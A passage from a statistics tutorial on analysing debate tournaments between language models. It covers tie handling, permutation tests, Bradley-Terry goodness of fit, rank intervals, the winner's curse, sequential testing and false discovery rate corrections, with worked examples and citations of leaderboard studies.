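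Disconnected groups also change the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of debaters minus the number of disconnected groups. Suppose A beats B 28 to 12 and C beats D 26 to 14, with no other matchups. There are four debaters but only two differences to estimate, so the test has 2 degrees of freedom. The correct p-value is 0.006, while using k - 1 = 3 degrees of freedom would give 0.017. Even the correct test can only detect differences within each pair.

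Some researchers restore the condition by removing competitors. Newman, for example, dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a data set on dominance contests. That is harmless when timing an algorithm, but in a test of equality it could remove the competitors whose extreme records are the best evidence against the null.

### Penalised and squared-error fits

A penalty that pulls the strengths towards each other keeps them finite. Newman's version is equivalent to giving each competitor two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Kargi and Salinas subtract 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood.

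With plenty of data, a weak penalty hardly matters. Adding Newman's imaginary games to the example reduces A's lead over C from 186 to 182 Elo points and leaves the test statistic at 15.7. The penalty matters most for a debater with a perfect record, whose rating would be infinite without it and so depends on how strong it is. A strong penalty also makes the test statistic too small to compare with the chi-square distribution. It is safest to use a penalised fit for the published ratings and an unpenalised one for the test.

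The same problem arises when researchers fit ratings by least squares, as Carro and colleagues did for their published Elo ratings. Squared error doesn't account for how surprising each gap between prediction and result is. Suppose a debater wins 20 of 40 trials when the ratings predict 58%, or 36 of 40 when they predict 98%. Both predictions are 8 percentage points too high, so they have the same squared error. But compared with a perfect fit, the first prediction lowers the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1.0 and the second by 6.7.

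Maximum-likelihood strengths give the largest possible likelihood, so any other ratings make the statistic smaller. A researcher who uses least-squares ratings in the formula therefore gets a conservative test, with a p-value that is too large. The error is small when the model fits well and can be large when some matchups are lopsided.

### Half-wins and repeated verdicts

Henniger and Poesia, Kargi and Salinas, and many other researchers count each tie as half a win for each side. Carro and colleagues did the same in their global test. This overstates the variance, as in the half-win test of the previous section.

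Only decisive trials add to the variance, so if a share t of the trials tie, the variance of one trial under the coin-flip null is

(1 - t) × 0.5² = (1 - t)/4

The likelihood formula assumes that each trial's score has a variance of 1/4 under the null, which is true only if no trial can tie. If every matchup has the same tie rate t, the statistic under the null is therefore about 1 - t times as large as the chi-square distribution predicts.

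Suppose again that each matchup in the example had 60 ties as well as its 40 decisive trials, so that t = 0.6. If each tie counts as half a win for each debater, the scores out of 100 are 56 for A against B, 60 for A against C and 54 for B against C. The test statistic falls to 6.1 and the p-value rises to 0.047. Dividing the statistic by 1 - t = 0.4 gives 15.3 and p = 0.0005, almost the same result as the test on decisive trials alone.

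Butler's simulations show the same shrinkage. Butler measured the spread of scores by the sum of their squares. If ten teams play each other four times and all finish level, that sum is 3,240. In simulated tournaments between equal teams, the sum exceeded 3,409 in 5% of tournaments without ties, and 3,308 in 5% of tournaments with 60% ties. Ties therefore reduced the excess over 3,240 from 169 to 68, or to 40%, which matches the formula.

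Some analyses also use quarter-points, for example when a debater wins three of four verdicts on a question. The factor 1 - t then becomes four times the average squared distance of a trial's score from 0.5. If tie rates differ greatly between matchups, a single factor is not enough. Dropping the ties is simpler, as is using a model with an explicit tie probability, described in the previous section.

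Counting repeated verdicts as separate trials has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, four verdicts per transcript with a correlation of 0.3 gave a design effect of 1.9, so the statistic is about 1.9 times too large. The table shows the resulting false positive rates for a test that should have a rate of 5%.

| | 3 debaters | 4 debaters | 10 debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% ties, counted as half-wins | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
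| 60% ties, counted as half-wins | 0.06% | 0.02% | below 0.001% |
| Four verdicts per transcript, counted separately | 21% | 25% | 45% |

Both errors grow with the number of debaters, because the wrong variance affects every square in the sum. For a single matchup, the same repeated verdicts would produce false positives only about 15% of the time. An analysis with both half-wins and repeated verdicts could be roughly right by luck, but the researcher couldn't tell this from the p-value.

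### Simulating the null distribution

A computer can replace the chi-square distribution with one that suits the actual tournament. The simplest version simulates coin flips:

1. Calculate the statistic from the real results.
2. Simulate a tournament with the same number of trials in each matchup. Each trial ties at the rate observed in its matchup, and a fair coin decides the others.
3. Calculate the statistic again in exactly the same way, with the same treatment of ties and the same penalty, if any.
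4. Repeat this 9,999 times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one, divided by 10,000.

Comparing the real statistic with simulated ones corrects for small samples, half-wins, penalties and least-squares ratings, because these affect both the real and simulated statistics. In the example, about four or five of the simulated tournaments should have a statistic as large as the real one. If refitting the model thousands of times would be slow, the spread of win totals can be used as the statistic instead.

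Simulated coin flips are independent, so they don't correct for repeated verdicts. The permutation test described earlier for a single matchup does correct for them, and it extends to a whole tournament. For each question in each matchup, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two debaters' names, then recalculates the global statistic.

If all matchups use the same questions, their results may also be related, because a debater that knows a lot about one question's topic may beat every opponent on it. It is then better to shuffle the names once per question and apply the new names to all matchups. With three debaters, each question has six possible shuffles. For example, A might become C, B might become A and C might become B in all three matchups. If the debaters are equally good, each shuffled set of results was as likely as the real one, so the shuffled tournaments show how large the statistic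 can be by chance.

### What a rejection establishes

A significant result means that at least one debater differs from the others, but it doesn't establish any order among them.

Suppose A, B and C have even records against each other, and each beats D 30 to 10. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 31.4 with 3 degrees of freedom, and p is below 0.000001. Yet the data don't support ranking A above B or B above C. If the three had finished a win or two apart, the p-value would have been about as small, and a table sorted by rating would have ranked them first, second and third.

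Butler analysed the Scottish football league of 1995–96, in which ten teams played each other four times and 22% of the games were drawn. The test statistic was 57.3 with 9 degrees of freedom after adjusting for draws and home advantage, so the teams clearly differed. Without the adjustment, it would have been 43.9. Comparing the teams in pairs, Butler found that Rangers and Celtic were significantly stronger than the bottom six. No other difference was significant, including those between those two and the teams in third and fourth place.

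The global test can be non-significant even when individual matchups are lopsided. If A beats B 30 to 10, B beats C 30 to 10 and C beats A 30 to 10, each debater has 40 wins. The fitted strengths are equal, so the statistic is exactly 0 and p = 1, although each matchup has an exact p-value of 0.002. A test with a separate win rate for every matchup gives a statistic of 31.4 with 3 degrees of freedom and easily detects the cycle. Researchers who suspect that some debaters do unusually well against particular opponents should therefore also test the matchups, even if the global test is not significant.

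## From a significant difference to a defensible ranking

A table of debaters sorted by rating implies more than the global test can support. Readers will assume that each debater is better than the ones below it, and that the gaps between ratings predict who would win each matchup. They will probably also assume that the order would hold for other questions.

### When one rating per debater is enough

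Bradley-Terry ratings can predict every matchup only if odds multiply, meaning that A's odds against C equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C. In the example tournament, A's odds against B are 26 to 14, or 1.86, and B's odds against C are 24 to 16, or 1.5. The product, 2.79, is close to A's actual odds against C of 30 to 10, or 3, so one strength per debater describes these results well.

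A goodness-of-fit test makes the same check for a tournament of any size. It compares the Bradley-Terry model with a model that gives every matchup its own win probability and therefore reproduces the observed win rates exactly. The statistic is

2 × Σ [wins × ln(wins / expected wins) + losses × ln(losses / expected losses)]

where the sum runs over the matchups and the fitted strengths give the expected numbers. The degrees of freedom are the number of matchups played minus the number of free strength differences, k - 1 for k debaters in a connected tournament. Three debaters leave 3 - 2 = 1 degree of freedom, four leave 6 - 3 = 3, and a full round robin of 20 leaves 190 - 19 = 171. The Swiss tournament of Khan and colleagues, with 40 matchups among 20 debaters, would leave 21.

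In the example, the statistic is 0.02 with 1 degree of freedom, so p is about 0.9. That is weak evidence for the model, because 40 trials per matchup are too few to test precisely whether odds multiply. The 95% confidence interval for A's true odds against C runs from about a third of the predicted odds to 3.4 times them.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. This could happen if A overwhelms B with long lists of evidence, B is good at finding the gap in C's arguments, and C is good at showing that most of A's evidence is irrelevant. With 40 decisive trials per matchup, each record is 28 to 12, which has an exact p-value of 0.017. All three debaters have 40 wins, so their fitted strengths are equal.

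| Comparison | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips against one strength per debater | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One strength per debater against separate win rates | 19.7 | 1 | 0.000009 |
| Coin flips against separate win rates | 19.7 | 3 | 0.0002 |

The first row is the global test, which again misses the cycle, and the second is the goodness-of-fit test, which detects it.

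A cycle can also produce a convincing ranking that is wrong. Suppose the win rates are the same, but A and C meet less often. A leads B 70 to 30, B leads C 70 to 30, and C leads A 14 to 6. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 82 Elo points above B and B 82 above C, and the global test gives p = 0.0006. The ratings imply that A beats C 72% of the time, although C has won 70% of their trials. Running a goodness-of-fit test would reveal the problem, since the statistic is 21.3 with 1 degree of freedom.

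Unequal schedules are common because both Swiss tournaments and online leaderboards match close competitors more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the Bradley-Terry model is false, the fitted strengths are still the best approximation to the results, but which strengths are best depends on how often each pair meets. Two organisers with different schedules could therefore get different rankings of the same models, and more data wouldn't remove the difference.

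To correct this, they divide each result's weight by the probability that the schedule chose that pair. The ratings then estimate the best fit to a tournament in which all pairs meet equally often. In the cycle above, this makes A, B and C equal. It also makes the ratings noisier, because the few results from rare pairs get large weights. The model can still be wrong after reweighting, so when the goodness-of-fit test rejects it, the table of matchups is a better summary than any list of ratings.

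### From strengths to ranks

If the model fits, the next step is to find out which differences in strength are clear. This requires the standard error of each difference, not of each rating, because the errors in two ratings are correlated.

In a matchup with n decisive trials and fitted win probability p, let w = n × p × (1 - p). With three debaters, the standard error of A's lead over B is

1 / √(w_AB + w_AC × w_BC / (w_AC + w_BC))

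The first term under the root comes from the trials between A and B. The second comes from their results against C, which count for less because they compare A and B only indirectly. Here the three weights are 9.03, 7.61 and 9.56, so the standard error is 1/√(9.03 + 4.24) = 0.27, or 48 Elo points. With more debaters, software computes the same quantity by inverting a matrix.

A 95% interval for one difference extends 1.96 standard errors each way. A ranking depends on all the differences, so it needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true differences. To find the multiplier that replaces 1.96, a computer draws many sets of random errors with the estimated correlations, records the largest standardised error in each set, and takes the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. The multiplier is 2.34 for these three differences and would be about 3.5 for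 20 debaters who all meet equally often.

| Difference | Elo lead | Standard error | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 112 | 48 | 18 to 205 | -0.1 to 223 |
| A over C | 186 | 50 | 89 to 283 | 70 to 302 |
| B over C | 74 | 47 | -18 to 166 | -36 to 184 |

The last step is to turn the intervals into possible ranks by counting resolved pairs. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, call a pair resolved if the interval for its difference excludes zero. A debater's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of debaters resolved as better, and its worst is the total number of debaters minus the number resolved as worse. Only A's lead over C is resolved here, so A could be first or second, B could hold any rank, and C could be second or third. If all the intervals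 contain the true differences, each debater's range of possible ranks includes its true rank.

A misses sole first place by a tenth of an Elo point, and one more win over B would have separated the two. The intervals rest on a normal approximation that isn't accurate to a tenth of a point, so it matters little which side of zero the limit falls on.

If the researcher decided in advance to ask only about A's rank, only the two differences involving A matter, and the multiplier falls to about 2.21. A leads B by 2.34 standard errors, which is more than the multiplier, so A's rank set shrinks to first place alone. Avelar Menendez and colleagues call this a marginal set. It is valid only for a debater chosen beforehand, so it can't be used for whichever debater finishes first.

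Rank intervals can be built from pairwise tests, or by resampling the data, ranking the debaters each time, and reporting the middle 95% of each one's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared the two methods in simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. When some models were truly tied, intervals from pairwise tests covered the true ranks 98% of the time, while resampled intervals covered them only 66% of the time. Their definition of coverage is strict, since if two models tie for first, each one's interval must include both first and second place, but readers need an interval that shows the tie. Resampling can miss one of those places because it tends to preserve whichever order chance produced.

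Real rank sets are often wide. Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted Chatbot Arena votes with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which strengths depend on the prompt. One analysis compared five models by prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-4-1106 was certainly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last, and only the order of the middle two was unresolved. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could hold any rank. Part of that widening comes from assuming that strength changes linearly with length, because small errors in the slope become large errors for long prompts.

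Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard on which the top model could have held any rank from 1 to 29. The rank sets of the top five models contained 27 ranks on average.

They then tested ways to narrow such sets, using ten language models and 10,000 simulated human votes per run. With human votes alone and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the rank sets correctly certified the best model and ruled out the other nine in 38% of runs. Concentrating the votes on models still in contention for first place raised this to 52%. Their own method, which adds a model judge's predictions, raised it to 74%.

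The method averages the judge's predictions on many prompts that no human has rated, then adds a correction, the average gap between human votes and predictions on the prompts that humans did rate. The correction removes any bias in the judge, and the method gives the predictions little weight if they are uninformative. This could suit debate tournaments in which human verdicts are the goal but model verdicts are much cheaper. A complete ranking is still hard to get right. In a related test with a different rule for choosing pairs, the estimated order of all ten models was exactly right in 29% of runs with human votes alone and 36% when the judge's predictions were added.

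### When each pair has met only two or three times

The LLM Debate Benchmark, which ranks language models by having them debate each other, shows how much a ranking can depend on the statistical model behind it. A mid-2026 snapshot had 35 debaters, or 595 possible pairs, and 1,569 results from side-swapped debates. Each result counts as one trial here, so the average pair had 2.6 trials.

Most pairs have too few trials to test separately, since a 3 to 0 record has a p-value of 0.25 and no matchup with fewer than six decisive trials can reach significance. But each debater took part in about 90 trials. In a balanced round robin of k similar debaters with n decisive trials per pair, the Bradley-Terry model makes each comparison as precise as nk/2 direct trials would. For 35 debaters and 2.6 trials per pair, that is about 46 trials, of which only 2.6 are direct. The comparison between two debaters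 therefore depends almost entirely on their results against others, and on the assumption that odds multiply.

Even with this help, the ratings are imprecise. If every trial were decisive and the debaters were close in strength, the standard error of the difference between two ratings would be about 51 Elo points. For two debaters named in advance, the difference would need to be 100 points to be significant. With simultaneous intervals for all 595 pairs, it would need to be almost 200 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 76%. Ties make the true figures larger.

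The usual goodness-of-fit test doesn't work with so few trials per pair. If two equal debaters have two decisive trials, half the time each wins one, which adds 0 to the statistic, and otherwise one debater wins both, which adds 2.77. The average is 1.39, but the chi-square distribution used for the test has a mean of 1 per pair. Over 595 such pairs, the statistic would average 825 instead of 595, so the test would reject a true model almost every time.

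One solution is to simulate the null distribution from the fitted strengths, rather than from coin flips as in the global test. Another is to test for a specific kind of misfit that involves fewer parameters. For example, a researcher could fit one set of strengths to political questions and another to scientific ones, and test whether two sets explain the results better than one. With 35 debaters, this test has 34 degrees of freedom, and each strength is estimated from dozens of trials.

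The benchmark's judges are another source of uncertainty. Their agreement was 0.58 with ties counted and 0.85 without. If these are plain shares of matching verdicts, at most 15 of the 42 percentage points of disagreement come from judges naming opposite winners. The rest come from one judge declaring a tie where another named a winner, so most of the disagreement is about whether a debate had a winner. The rule for declaring ties may matter as much to the ratings as the choice of judge.

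### The leader's rating is usually too high

The debater with the highest rating is likely to be both good and lucky, so its rating is likely to overestimate its skill. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If all 35 debaters in the benchmark were equally good, chance alone would still put the leader about 75 Elo points above the average and the last debater about 75 below it, under the same assumptions as before. Ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they assume the researcher chose the debater without looking at its results.

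Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias on leaderboards that score each model on a fixed set of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. Correcting for the bias lowered their score to 78.3%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

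To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, found the winner on that sample, and recorded how far its score there exceeded its score on the full set. The samples had to be smaller than the full set because ordinary resampling is unreliable when leaders are nearly tied. They scaled down the average excess to allow for the full set's larger size. As a check, they chose the winner on one half of the tasks and rescored it on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

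Their correction applies to average scores, not Bradley-Terry ratings, but splitting the data works for both. A researcher can use half of the questions to find the leading debater and the other half to estimate its lead. The estimate is somewhat less precise, but selecting the leader doesn't bias it. The leader may also change. In the resampled SWE-bench leaderboards, the two leaders each finished first only about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked entry finished first 26% of the time.

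### Rankings that change with the question

A significant overall lead can also be an average of opposite leads on different kinds of prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found an extreme case among ten models on Chatbot Arena. Grok-4 was certainly last on prompts with several tags typical of complex coding tasks, but certainly first on prompts tagged as creative. Qwen-Max ranked between first and third on the coding prompts and between fourth and tenth on the creative ones.

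Most of their other results are less clear. They estimated rank sets for prompts with a single tag, and the top-ranked model for creative writing could have been as low as seventh, while the one for problem solving could have been as low as eighth. These sets are marginal, so each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the tables contain 100 of them. A reader who picks out the most striking entries should expect some to be wrong. The analysis also treats turns of the same conversation as independent comparisons, which probably makes the sets too narrow.

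A ranking may depend more on language than on the type of task. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings fitted to one language or language family had much wider gaps between models than the global ranking, while rankings fitted to one type of task looked similar to the global one.

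Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They stress that most decisive votes "cancel" (an opposite vote exists for the same pair), and put the share at nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another. But 72% of votes would also cancel if all voters had the same tastes and the better model won 64% of the time. They also describe the top 50 models as indistinguishable because only 50 Elo points separate them, which they convert to a 53% chance of winning. The Elo formula gives 57%, and about 400 decisive votes between two models would usually distinguish that from 50%.

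The wide gaps within languages are partly due to small samples, since a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models. A ranking with so many parameters fitted to so few votes will also predict those votes well. The better evidence for a real difference is that random groups of votes didn't produce such wide gaps. A likelihood-ratio test with separate strengths for each language would show how much of the difference is real.

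Avelar Menendez and colleagues found large changes between tasks in data from the same source, while Moondra and colleagues found small ones. The two analyses measured different things. Most prompts have several tags, so a ranking from all votes tagged "creative" also reflects the other tags on those prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues instead used their model to predict the ranking for a particular combination of tags, which isolates the effect but assumes that the effects of tags add up.

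A researcher ranking debaters from a tournament has to choose which unit to treat as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. When they treated each answer as an independent unit, the models were clearly separated. When they treated each subject as one unit, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis supports a claim about this set of questions, and the second supports a claim about new subjects. A debate researcher who wants to generalise beyond the tournament's topics should therefore resample whole topics.

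Work on leaderboards by the same authors also predicts a model's rank on a single new task. The method computes a rank interval for each existing task, sorts the lower and upper limits separately, and takes a low quantile of the lower limits and a high quantile of the upper limits. The resulting interval is wide if a model does well on some tasks and badly on others, even if its average rank is known precisely.

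In very large tournaments, by contrast, even differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a lead exceeds a margin fixed in advance, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU. In a debate matchup, that could mean testing whether A's win rate exceeds 55% instead of 50%.

### Adding debates until the result is significant

All the intervals so far assume that the researcher chose the number of debates in advance and analysed them once. In practice, a researcher may run 50 questions, find p = 0.08 and run 50 more. If the second batch gives p = 0.04, they would naturally stop, although they would have continued if it had given p = 0.06.

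Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated testing of accumulating data raises the false positive rate. With a 5% test after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, and with 20 batches it is 25%. Someone who keeps flipping a fair coin and testing the results will eventually get a significant one, because the lead measured in standard errors fluctuates enough to cross any fixed threshold.

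Rankings are more prone to error because every pair adds another chance of a mistake. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard rank sets with a nominal error rate of 5% contained at least one false statement in 30% of runs when based on McNemar's exact test, and in 51% when based on a normal approximation. With a single planned check, both error rates were below 4%.

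A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results after each debate and stop for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes 30% of the current wealth on A before each decisive trial, at even odds. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a loss by 0.7. If A and B are equally good, the average factor is (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. If the wealth reaches 20, the researcher can immediately reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

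To allow for a lead in either direction, the test splits the starting unit equally between two gamblers, one backing each debater, and adds up their wealth. In the example tournament, the totals after 40 trials are 37 for A against C, 3.1 for A against B and 0.9 for B against C. Only the first passes the threshold of 20. Its reciprocal, 1/37 = 0.027, is a p-value that remains valid under any stopping rule. It is larger than the ordinary exact p-value for the same record, 0.002, because it allows for stopping at any time.

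That disadvantage is smaller than it seems, because the researcher can stop early when the lead is large. If A's true win rate is 65%, the total reaches 20 after roughly 85 trials on average. An ordinary test planned for 80% power also needs 85 trials, and it misses the difference in one case out of five. But the first figure assumes a stake of 30%, which is ideal for a 65% win rate, and a poorly chosen stake means more trials. Khosravi and Huo avoid guessing the stake by averaging over several gamblers with stakes between 3% and 50%.

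To turn these bets into a ranking, the method lists every possible order of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 such orders. Under each order, some bets should lose or break even, and the method permanently discards the order once the average wealth from those bets reaches 20. It then reports whatever the remaining orders have in common. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 checks, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

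The method requires a score for every model on every question, so Khosravi and Huo exclude data in which pairs of models compete on different prompts. They point instead to a method by Gu and colleagues (2026) for such data, which follows each ordered pair separately and divides the 5% error rate among them. Three debaters form six ordered pairs, so a gambler who backs one debater against another would need to turn 1 unit into 120. The gambler who backs A against C has only 74 after 40 trials. With the 35 debaters of the LLM Debate Benchmark, the target would be 23,800. A gambler could never reach it in two or three trials per pair, because three wins in a row at even odds multiply a stake by at most 8.

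Small tournaments could meet Khosravi and Huo's requirement by having every pair debate every question. Each debater's score on a question would be its average result against all opponents, which lies between 0 and 1. The questions would have to come in random order, and the researcher could check the ranking only after all pairs had finished a question. The ranks would then refer to average performance against this field of debaters, so they would be meaningful even when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the data, though adding or removing a debater could change the order.

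## Controlling false discoveries across many matchups

A round robin of k debaters has k(k - 1)/2 matchups, which is 6 for four debaters, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. As calculated earlier, twenty equally good debaters would produce up to 9.5 false positives on average at the 5% level (7.3 with exact tests on 40 decisive trials each). At least one false positive is then almost certain, and if a researcher reports only the significant matchups, every reported difference will be false.

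The usual remedy is a stricter cut-off. How strict it needs to be depends on which kind of error the researcher wants to limit.

### Two error rates

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family, the set of tests corrected together. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that controlling this rate was often stricter than researchers needed. They proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of rejections that are false.

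If no debaters differ, every rejection is false, so any rejection makes the false share 100%, and the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the familywise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is usually lower. If one of ten rejections is false, for example, it counts as a full familywise error, but the false share is only 0.1.

Familywise control at 5% supports the claim that every difference on the list is real, since at most 5% of tournaments produce a list with any errors. FDR control supports only the claim that most of the differences are real, and it limits the false share only on average over many tournaments. In a list of five, the false share must be a multiple of 20%, so an average of 5% means most such lists contain no errors and a few are at least 20% wrong.

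### Three corrections on six p-values

Suppose four debaters produce the six p-values below. The other columns show the threshold that each method sets at an error rate of 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
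| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the six tests here uses a threshold of 0.0083. The familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 6 × 0.0083 ≈ 0.05. The correction rejects two null hypotheses.

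Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The thresholds can rise because, if the first rejection was correct, at most five true null hypotheses remain. The third p-value is below its threshold (0.011 against 0.0125) and the fourth is above (0.021 against 0.0167), so Holm rejects three hypotheses. Holm also controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests, and it always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni, whose only advantage is that it is easier to explain.

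The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value of rank i the threshold i × q/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

Here the sixth p-value fails (0.21 against 0.05) and the fifth passes (0.034 against 0.0417), so the procedure rejects five.

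Step 4 applies even to p-values above their own thresholds. If the six p-values were 0.0004, 0.018, 0.026, 0.034, 0.040 and 0.21, the second, third and fourth would exceed their thresholds, but the fifth would not, so the procedure would reject the first five hypotheses. If the fifth p-value were 0.042, the procedure would reject only the first. A change of 0.002 in a single p-value can therefore cut the list of significant matchups from five to one, which is a good reason to publish all the p-values.

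The rule is easier to understand as a limit on the estimated share of rejections that are false. If we reject every hypothesis with a p-value up to 0.034, we expect at most 6 × 0.034 = 0.204 false positives. This cut-off gives five rejections, so the estimated false share is 0.204/5, or 4.1%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure makes as many rejections as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q.

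Their example was a trial of two heart attack treatments, with 15 comparisons in one family. Nine p-values were below 0.05. Three of those results remained significant under Bonferroni, and four under the new procedure. The fourth, which was the most important result, was the drop in deaths in hospital (p = 0.0095).

### Adjusted p-values

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment multiplies the p-value of rank i by m/i, then replaces any result that is larger than a later one with the smallest later result. The six p-values in the table become 0.0024, 0.009, 0.022, 0.032, 0.041 and 0.21. In the second example, the adjusted values for ranks two to five are all 0.048, because the result for rank five is smaller than those for ranks two to four and replaces them.

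A matchup's adjusted p-value is the lowest false discovery rate level q at which the procedure would reject the hypothesis that the two debaters are equal. It isn't the probability that this hypothesis is true, and it can change when the results of other matchups change.

A permutation test also needs enough shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, but the first threshold for 190 matchups is 0.05/190 = 0.00026. No matchup could be significant unless at least four were.

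### Why the bound holds

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, give a short proof for independent tests. Take one matchup between equal debaters. The other p-values determine how many rejections there would be in total, k, if this matchup were one of them. To be one of them, its p-value must be at or below k × q/m, which happens with probability k × q/m. When it happens, this matchup makes up 1/k of the rejections. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

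(k × q/m) × (1/k) = q/m

whatever k is. If m₀ of the m matchups are between equal debaters, adding up their contributions gives an FDR of q × m₀/m. With two equal pairs among six matchups and q = 5%, the true FDR is 1.7%.

The proof requires independence at the step where it multiplies probabilities. That step treats k as fixed by the other matchups and uses the ordinary chance of a small p-value in this one. It fails if this matchup tends to produce small p-values when k is large.

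### Matchups that share a debater

Head-to-head tests on separate debates are independent even when they share a debater, so the proof covers them. For example, the tests of A against B and A against C are independent because A's skill is fixed and the luck in each matchup comes from its own debates. An unusually good run against B doesn't make one against C any more likely.

Sharing questions across matchups can make their results correlated. Suppose A wins 70% of decisive trials on technology questions and 30% on moral ones, against both B and C. If the two types are equally common, A is even with both opponents overall. But if the random draw includes extra technology questions and every matchup uses them, A will get a false lead over both B and C. In this example, A's results against the two on the same question have a correlation of 0.16. Giving each matchup its own questions, or fixing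 the mix of types in advance, brings that correlation to zero.

A judge's preference for debater A's style raises A's win rate in every rerun of the tournament, so it doesn't make the tests dependent. But if a researcher generalizes the results to other judges, the findings that A beats its opponents could all be false together, and no correction for multiple testing can fix that.

### Comparisons from fitted ratings

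Leads computed from Bradley-Terry strengths are correlated, because debater A's estimated strength enters every comparison that involves A. If all strengths are estimated equally precisely, A's lead over B and A's lead over C have a correlation of +0.5. A's lead over B and B's lead over C have a correlation of -0.5, because overestimating B's strength shrinks the first lead and inflates the second.

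Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still controls the FDR under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. Given a higher value of any one test statistic whose null hypothesis is true, the probability that the statistics together lie in any "increasing" set must never be lower. An increasing set is one that the statistics can't leave when any of them goes up. Comparisons of every pair of debaters don't meet this condition, but one-sided tests of several new debaters against one baseline do, at least when the errors are normally distributed, because underrating the baseline makes all the new debaters look better.

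The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. For the six matchups among four debaters, the sum is 2.45, so q falls from 0.05 to 0.020, and the procedure rejects only two hypotheses in the example, while Holm's rejects three. Holm's procedure is usually the better choice for a tournament of this size, because its familywise guarantee also limits the FDR under any dependence. With 190 matchups the sum is 5.83, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold is higher than Holm's from the sixth-smallest p-value until almost the end of the list.

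The stricter version may be unnecessary for pairwise comparisons. Williams, Jones and Tukey (1999), in *Controlling Error in Multiple Comparisons*, compared American states' results on a national school test, a problem with the same structure as a tournament table. Their simulations suggested that the ordinary procedure kept the false discovery rate within the chosen level, and they called it "the best available choice". They did not prove this, and Benjamini and Yekutieli listed the question as open two years later.

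Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the conjecture for large numbers of groups with many observations in each. The proof has little bearing on small tournaments. It requires a very large gap between at least one pair, nearly 14 standard errors with 20 equally well measured groups. It also assumes that each group's average comes from its own data, whereas one debate affects two debaters' ratings.

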